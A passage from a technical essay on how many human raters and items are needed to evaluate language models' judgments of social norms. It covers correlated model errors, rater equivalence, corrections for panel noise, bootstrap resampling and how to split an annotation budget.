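If each model's answer is worth four people's and the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average answer of ten people is more accurate than the average of any number of models.

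The same formula gives the number of independent estimates that would be as accurate as the $N$ correlated ones:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho_{\text{err}}}$$

In the 2025 American study, the four models' errors had correlations of 0.29 to 0.60. Four equally accurate models with errors correlated in that range would be worth 1.4 to 2.1 independent ones.

Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 questions about quantities that can only be roughly estimated. They describe the expected squared error of an average of $N$ answers from one model as

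$$b^2 + A + \frac{B}{N}$$

where $b$ is the model's average error over all questions, $A$ is the variance of its typical error from one question to the next, and $B$ is the variance of its repeated answers to the same question. Because $A$ was about ten times as large as $B$, thirty answers were worth only about 1.1 independent ones. Averaging thirty answers reduced the typical error by a median of 1.7 percent. Without the errors that a model repeats on each question, the reduction would have been at least 74 percent.

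At the measured correlation of 0.59, thirty answers from thirty different models would be worth about 1.65 independent ones. When copies of a model saw one another's answers and could revise their own, the spread within a group fell by 93 percent, but the shared error hardly changed. Agreement among copies of a model is therefore poor evidence that they are right. The models had between 3 and 72 billion parameters and the questions were not about norms, so these figures may not apply to larger models' norm judgments.

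Adding weaker models to a majority vote can make it less accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but models that were wrong gave the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

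Choosing only strong models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are substantially more correlated among accurate models and among models that share a developer or base architecture. Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear difference between models of the same family and others, so using models from several companies does not guarantee independent errors.

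### Adding people to a model

Adding people can improve accuracy more than adding a second model, because people's errors differ from the model's. In the constructed example, the best combination gives the model the same weight as four people. With that weighting, the model and four people together have a squared error of 0.5, the same as eight people.

The weights matter most in small groups. A simple average of the constructed model and one person has a squared error of 1.25, which is worse than the model alone. Giving the model four times the person's weight lowers the error to 0.8. A designer who asks one nurse to check a robot's norm judgments should therefore not give the nurse's rating and the model's equal weight.

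The mixed results in *Wisdom from Diversity*, by Abels and Lenaerts, also fit this explanation. The paper compared people and models on headlines chosen to provoke biased answers. Majority voting raised people's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.611 and models' accuracy from 0.61 to 0.652. With simple averaging of answers, groups that mixed people and models did better than people alone but worse than models alone. When the researchers included only models with high scores on a general knowledge test, the mixed groups outperformed even a group of strong models.

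Averaging can also make a shared bias easier to see. Only a minority of the models showed a gender-related bias individually, but the models' combined answers were significantly biased. Random variation in each model's answers had probably hidden a small bias that most of the models shared.

### Judging social scenes in films

In *GPT-4V shows human-like social perceptual capabilities at phenomenological and neural levels*, Santavirta, Wu and colleagues (2025) at the University of Turku compared a model with both individuals and groups. They showed people 234 short film clips and 468 stills from them. Ten people rated how strongly each of 136 features was present, such as crying, whispering or ignoring someone. The study covers what people perceive in a scene, not what they consider appropriate, but a robot needs to perceive a scene before it can apply a norm.

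The paper calls the model GPT-4V, but the reported results come from GPT-4.1, an April 2025 version that newer models have overtaken. The researchers collected five ratings from the model for each item and averaged them. For each clip, the model received eight frames and a speech transcript. The table shows average correlations with the mean of human ratings.

| | Images | Clips |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.59 | 0.66 |
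| GPT-4.1 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Mean of five people | 0.75 | 0.81 |

The model did better than a single person on 95 percent of features for images and 85 percent for clips. Compared with five people, it was statistically indistinguishable for images but significantly worse for clips.

These comparisons favor the model, because the three rows have different targets. Santavirta and colleagues scored the model against the mean of all ten people, one person against the mean of the other nine, and each group of five against the mean of the other five. The formulas for panel reliability suggest that the model would have correlated with the mean of five people at about 0.69 for images and 0.70 for clips. On that basis, its ratings were worth about three people for images and two for clips. Both numbers are rough because they come from averages over features, and people agree much more on some features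 than on others.

An average over features also hides where the model is unreliable. For clips, its correlation with people was 0.93 for crying but only 0.27 for ignoring someone. It did much worse than one person on yelling and whispering, perhaps because a transcript doesn't show how loudly someone speaks. A robot that has to notice when a patient is being ignored would need a person's judgment, even if the model's average rater equivalence were high.

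### What the number depends on

Rater equivalence is easy to understand and to convert into money, since a project manager knows what four raters cost. But it depends on how much people disagree as well as on how accurate the model is. In the constructed example, it is the variance of people's deviations divided by the variance of the model's errors. The same model would be worth nine people if their answers scattered by 3 points instead of 2, and one person if they scattered by 1. A model can therefore have a higher rater equivalence on contested behaviors than on behaviors that nearly everyone judges alike, even if its errors are the same size.

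The population matters for the same reason. In a second community whose true means differ from the first's by a standard deviation of 1, the constructed model's unchanged answers would be worth two people instead of four. Eriksson and colleagues corrected for GPT-5's tendency to rate too high or too low in each society, and found that its average error still ranged from 0.60 to 1.34 points. If people disagreed equally in every society, the model would be worth about five times as many people where its error was smallest as where it was largest.

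It is also important to name the community in the prompt. When Eriksson and colleagues named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the United States was second closest. A rater equivalence measured with "in Japan" in the prompt would not apply to a robot whose prompt left it out.

The choice of measure can determine whether a model's answer is worth more or less than one person's. Adding 2 points to each of the constructed model's answers raises its squared error from 1 to 5, so by that measure the model is worth less than one person. It is still worth four people by correlation, which doesn't change when every answer shifts by the same amount.

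A rater equivalence based on means doesn't measure whether a model reproduces the spread of opinion. The constructed model gives one number per item, which is as accurate as the mean of four people. Their individual answers would also show whether they disagreed, which could matter more to a care home than a slightly better average. Researchers can include the spread by asking the model what share of people would give each answer, predicting the same shares from small panels, and scoring both with cross-entropy. The rater equivalence is then the number of people one would have to ask to predict the division of opinion as well as the model does.

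## How many items and raters are needed

The number of raters per item determines how precisely researchers know each item's target, and the number of items determines how precisely they know the model's overall score. Adding more of one can't make up for having too few of the other. For example, the constructed model's correlation with panels of five raters settles near 0.82 as researchers add items, although its correlation with the true means is 0.89.

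Extra raters also can't make a panel represent a population they don't come from. Suppose a designer needs the norms of a second community, whose true means differ from the first community's by a standard deviation of 1, but recruits raters from the first. The mean of $k$ such raters' answers estimates the second community's norms with a squared error of $1 + 4/k$, which stays above 1 however many people answer. Four people from the second community give a squared error of 1, so they estimate its norms better than any number of people from the first. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, likewise caution that a significance test accounts for sampling error but not for an unrepresentative sample.

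### Raters and the precision of each target

In the constructed example, the standard error of a panel mean is $2/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.89 points, with five raters and $2/\sqrt{40}$, or 0.32 points, with 40. This noise adds to the model's measured error. The model's squared error against the true means is 1.0, but researchers would measure 1.8 on average with five raters per item (1 + 4/5) and 1.1 with 40 (1 + 4/40). They can estimate the excess from the raters' disagreement and subtract it:

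$$\text{corrected squared error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[(m_i-\bar y_i)^2 - \frac{s_i^2}{k_i}\right]$$

Here $k_i$ is the number of raters who answered item $i$, and $s_i^2$ is the variance of their answers, calculated by dividing by $k_i-1$. Suppose five people rate an item 2, 6, 7, 7 and 8, and the model answers 5. The panel mean is 6, so the model's squared error is 1. The variance of the ratings is 5.5. Dividing it by the five raters gives 1.1, and subtracting that from 1 gives a corrected value of −0.1. A true squared error can't be negative for a single item, but the average of the corrected values over many items is right.

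The correction requires at least two raters per item, because disagreement can't be measured from a single rating. Like the correction for attenuation, it assumes that the model has not seen the ratings.

Mean absolute error has no equally simple correction. If the errors are bell-shaped and centered on zero, researchers can convert it to a squared error, subtract the part due to panel noise and convert back. This would lower GPT-4.5's error on the American norms from 0.68 to about 0.63, so panel noise explains little of it.

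The standard error formula assumes that a rater's deviations on different items are unrelated. If strictness accounts for a quarter of people's variance and the same five people rate every item, their average strictness shifts all the targets together, typically by about 0.45 points. Adding items does not reduce this shift. If 555 people each rate a random selection of items, as in the American survey, the shift is about 0.04 points.

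Estimating a response distribution takes larger panels than estimating a mean. On the 60 percent item, the total variation distance between two panels of five people averages about 0.24, compared with 0.09 for two panels of 40. Small panels also make good and bad predictions harder to tell apart. A prediction of 60 percent, the true share, differs from a panel of five by 0.17 on average, and a prediction of 50 percent differs by 0.20. With 40 raters, the distances are 0.06 and 0.11.

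### Items and the precision of the overall score

A confidence interval shows which values of a score are compatible with the data. Chance can push a high correlation down further than up, because it cannot exceed 1, so statisticians first transform the correlation to a scale on which the interval is symmetric:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error of } z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N-3}}$$

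For a correlation of 0.82 over 16 items, $z$ is 1.16 and its standard error is 0.28. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 0.61 to 1.70, which converts back to correlations of 0.55 to 0.94.

| Number of items | 95 percent interval for a correlation of 0.82 |
|---|---|
| 16 | 0.55 to 0.94 |
| 50 | 0.70 to 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.74 to 0.88 |
| 200 | 0.77 to 0.86 |
| 555 | 0.79 to 0.85 |

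The first row has 16 items, as many as there were videos in the robot communication study by Wachowiak and colleagues. They reported rank correlations, which have slightly wider intervals than the one in that row. Their 0.82 for GPT-4 is an average over six questions, so it is more precise than a single correlation, but all six questions used the same videos.

The interval in the last row is narrow but excludes 0.89. A study of the constructed model with 555 items and five raters per item would therefore precisely estimate the wrong quantity, unless the researchers corrected for panel noise.

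The standard error of a mean absolute error is the standard deviation of the absolute errors divided by $\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of items. With 40 raters per item, the constructed model's error of 0.84 has a margin of about ±0.31 points with 16 items and ±0.05 with 555. To compare two models, researchers should subtract one model's absolute error from the other's on each item and compute a confidence interval for the average difference, since some items are harder for both models.

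### Resampling items and people together

Formulas for confidence intervals assume that items are independent, and many scores have no simple formula. Researchers can instead use the bootstrap, which imitates repeating the study by drawing new samples from the existing data.

1. Draw items at random until there are as many as in the data set, allowing repeats.
2. For each drawn item, draw the same number of raters as answered it, again allowing repeats.
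3. Recalculate the panel means and the model's score.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and measure how much the score varies.

Resampling the items while keeping each panel's answers fixed shows how the score might change with other behaviors. To see how it might also change with other people, the raters have to be resampled too. In simulations by Homan and colleagues, tests that resampled both needed less data to detect a real difference between two models than standard tests that first averaged each panel's answers.

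The bootstrap inflates squared error when panels are small, because resampling raters adds panel noise a second time. With five raters per item, the constructed model's squared error would average about 2.4 in the resampled data, compared with 1.8 in the original. Researchers should therefore use the resampled scores to set the width of the interval and center it on the original score.

Step 2 also treats one person's answers to different items as unrelated. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) compares it with two methods that keep those answers connected. If everyone rated every item, the first method draws whole raters, so a strict person's answers are either all included or all left out. If separate groups rated separate batches of items, the second draws batches first, then items and raters within each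 batch.

On a set of toxic comments, researchers needed 500 answers to detect a difference in accuracy when they ignored who had given each answer, and 2,500 when they drew whole batches. The American norm survey fits neither method exactly, because each participant rated a different, overlapping set of items. A reasonable adaptation would be to draw each participant's ratings together, and to draw behaviors and situations as well.

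Related items also have to be treated as a group when estimating uncertainty. If a test has 20 scenarios, each in ten versions with different names or wording, a model that gets one version wrong will probably get the other nine wrong too. When errors on versions of the same scenario correlate at 0.5, the 200 items carry about as much information as 36 independent ones (200 divided by 1 + 9 × 0.5). The interval for a correlation of 0.82 is then roughly 0.67 to 0.90, wider than the 0.77 to 0.86 calculated for 200 independent items.

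The remedy is to sample whole scenarios, including all the versions of each one. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, follow the same principle with translations. To test for a difference between two translation systems, they shuffle the system labels while keeping all the passages from one document together.

Norm data sets often contain groups of related items. The 555 American items reuse the same behaviors and situations, and GPT-4.5 rated reading far too low both in church and in class. The 9,000 robot questions by Abrams and colleagues cover only nine norms or conflicts between norms, so they are strong evidence about those nine but weak evidence about norms in general.

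### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a researcher can afford 2,000 answers and wants to know the constructed model's squared error, which is really 1.0.

| Raters per item | Items | Average score before correction | Standard error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 3.0 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 400 | 1.8 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 200 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| 40 | 50 | 1.1 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 20 | 1.04 | 0.33 |

Without the correction, small panels give a badly inflated score. With it, about five raters per item is best, and 40 raters leave too few items. For a budget of $B$ answers and $K$ raters per item, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

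$$\frac{2K}{B}\left(\sigma_d^2+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{K}\right)^2$$

where $\sigma_d^2$ is the variance of the model's errors and $\sigma_e^2$ that of people's deviations. This is smallest when $K$ equals $\sigma_e^2/\sigma_d^2$, which is the model's rater equivalence. The constructed model is worth four people, and the uncertainty in estimating people's disagreement raises the best number to five. A model worth 16 people would need about 16 raters per item, so panels that were adequate for older models may be too small for better ones.

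For ranking two models by squared error with a fixed number of ratings, one rater per item is best, because panel noise adds the same amount to both scores on average. If the models' errors have standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, the true difference in squared error is 1.25. That difference is about seven standard errors with 2,000 items and one rater each, but only 2.4 with 50 items and 40 raters each.

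Research on translation supports this conclusion. Riley and colleagues had three professional translators rate each translated document, then used the nearly 140,000 ratings to simulate smaller studies and check how often a repeated study would preserve the direction of every significant difference between systems. Rating each translation once was consistently more reliable than rating half as many documents twice. Reliability also improved greatly when one person rated every system's translation of the same document, since that person's strictness then affected all the systems. The raters were experts, and the study concerned only rankings, not how good any one system was.

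*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result by Dorner and Hardt that, under particular assumptions about comparing two models, a large enough budget is better spent on labeling more items than on relabeling the same ones.

Homan and colleagues reached a different conclusion for other measures. They simulated ratings resembling real data on toxic and offensive posts, and compared a model whose answers followed the human distribution with a slightly worse one. For a fixed number of answers, using as many as 100 raters per item could make the difference easier to detect by mean absolute error or average Wasserstein distance. Even with 1,000 items, the difference in mean absolute error was significant only with at least 25 raters per item.

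When the measure was the share of items on which one model came closer to the human ratings, adding items helped more than adding raters. Small changes in two models' errors rarely change which model is closer. If their errors on an item are 0.10 and 0.12, and a new panel of raters changes the first to 0.11, the first model is still closer.

Panel noise also shrinks the measured differences between models in mean absolute error, but not in squared error. Suppose one model predicts the true means exactly and another has errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. Their true mean absolute errors differ by 0.40, but the measured difference is about 0.05 with one rater per item, 0.22 with 40 and 0.27 with 100.

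Larger panels also did better in the simulation because each model gave as many answers per item as there were raters, which reduced the noise in the models' averages. Researchers can get extra answers from a model without recruiting more raters. The advice to use up to 100 raters therefore applies best to comparisons between very good models, and less to a model that gives one fixed answer.

Pandita and colleagues repeated the exercise in May 2026 with real answers instead of simulated ones. In one data set, which Omar and colleagues also used, 123 people each rated all 350 chatbot conversations for safety. The other has 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity by five people. They created a worse model by replacing 30 percent of a model's answers at random. They then looked for the smallest budget that revealed the difference between the two models, and the best number of raters per item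 at that budget.

The mean absolute error here compares the share of raters who chose each label, so it measures the distance between distributions. By this measure, taking each rater's habits into account raised the best number of raters from 40 to 100 for the conversations and from 9 to 20 for the comments. For the comments, the budget also doubled, from 500 to 1,000 answers. The number of items stayed at about 50, so the extra answers went to more raters per item.

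| Measure | Best number of raters, safety | Best number of raters, toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the most popular label | 40 | 1 |
| Macro F1 on the most popular label | 40 | 1 |
| Share of items on which a model is closer | 100 | 4 |
| Mean absolute error between shares | 100 | 20 |
| Cross-entropy above its minimum | 100 | 40 |

Measures that use the whole distribution of labels generally work better with more raters, while measures based on the most popular label can do well with few raters and more items. The data matter as much as the measure, though. On the safety conversations, where people often disagree, every measure in the table worked best with at least 40 raters.

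These numbers are approximate. Above ten raters, the researchers tried only 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, so the best number for the conversations could be higher than 100. When they replaced 20 percent of the worse model's answers instead of 30 percent, the increases were smaller, from 80 to 100 and from 8 to 10. Only five people rated each comment, so a simulated panel of 20 repeats their answers.

With 100 raters per item, a budget of 1,000 answers covers only ten items, which here are conversations. That can be enough in this case because the researchers spread the worse model's mistakes randomly over all the items. Real models make some of their worst mistakes on a few items, such as reading in church. If a model badly misjudges 2 percent of behaviors, a ten-item test has an 82 percent chance of including none of them, while a 200-item test has a 2 percent chance.

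When a model learns from people's answers, the best number of raters also depends on the measure. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) examines this by training models on answers from 3 to 100 raters per item.

### About 100 items for a replacement decision

Deciding whether a model can replace one rater takes less data than measuring how good it is. Omar and colleagues took the models that passed their replacement test with 300 items and looked for the smallest number of items each model needed to pass. This minimum averaged between 70 and 150 for every model but one, with a median of 111. In simulations, models that were more accurate than people passed 88 percent of the time with 100 items and 94 percent with 150.

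The pass-or-fail decision stabilizes with fewer items than the test statistic does. The statistic still changed by as much as 0.05 between 200 and 300 items, which matters when researchers compare two models that both pass. Yes-or-no questions need more data than questions with four or more possible answers. With 200 items, simulated models that were better than people passed only 82 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions, compared with at least 98 percent when there were four or more answers.

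Larger panels made little difference. On six data sets with low agreement, 49 of 55 results were the same with ten raters as with three. In the other six results, the model failed with three raters and narrowly passed with ten.

These numbers do not apply to estimating distributions. The replacement test combines all the items into one measure of agreement, so noise in individual panels largely averages out. Distributions have to be accurate for each item, and three yes-or-no answers can only give a share of 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent. On the 60 percent item, two panels of three differ by about 30 percentage points on average, and adding items does not reduce this difference.

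### Suitable numbers for each reference standard

The numbers in the table are starting points for data like the constructed example, where people's ratings scatter by about 2 points. They apply to independent items, so a group of closely related versions of one item should count as little more than one item. If a model will serve several communities, each community needs its own panel.

| Human reference standard and purpose | Raters per item | Items | Reasoning |
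|---|---|---|---|
| Panel mean, to measure one model's error | 5 to 10 with the correction, 40 without | 200 to 400 | The correction removes panel noise on average, so more of the budget can go to items. |
| Panel mean or individual raters, to rank models by squared error | 1, with a second rater on some items | As many as possible | Noise adds equally to every model's score, and the second rater reveals how much people disagree. |
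| Majority answer | 40 or more | About 400 | A panel of 41 finds the true majority on a 60 percent item about 90 percent of the time. With 400 items, an accuracy of 80 percent has a margin of 4 points. |
| Response distribution | 40, or about 120 for small differences | 100 or more | The noise floor on a 60 percent item is 0.09 with 40 raters and 0.05 with 120. |
| One held-out person | 5 or more | About 50 per person | Noise in the target affects the person and the model equally, but a person's score on a few items is mostly chance. |
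| Panel with one rater replaced by a model | 3 | 100, or more than 200 for yes-or-no questions | The test combines all items into one decision, and larger panels rarely change it. |
| Panels of increasing size, for rater equivalence | At least one more than the largest panel compared | Several hundred | One rater supplies the target. Going from four people to five lowers the squared error against that rater only from 5.0 to 4.8. |
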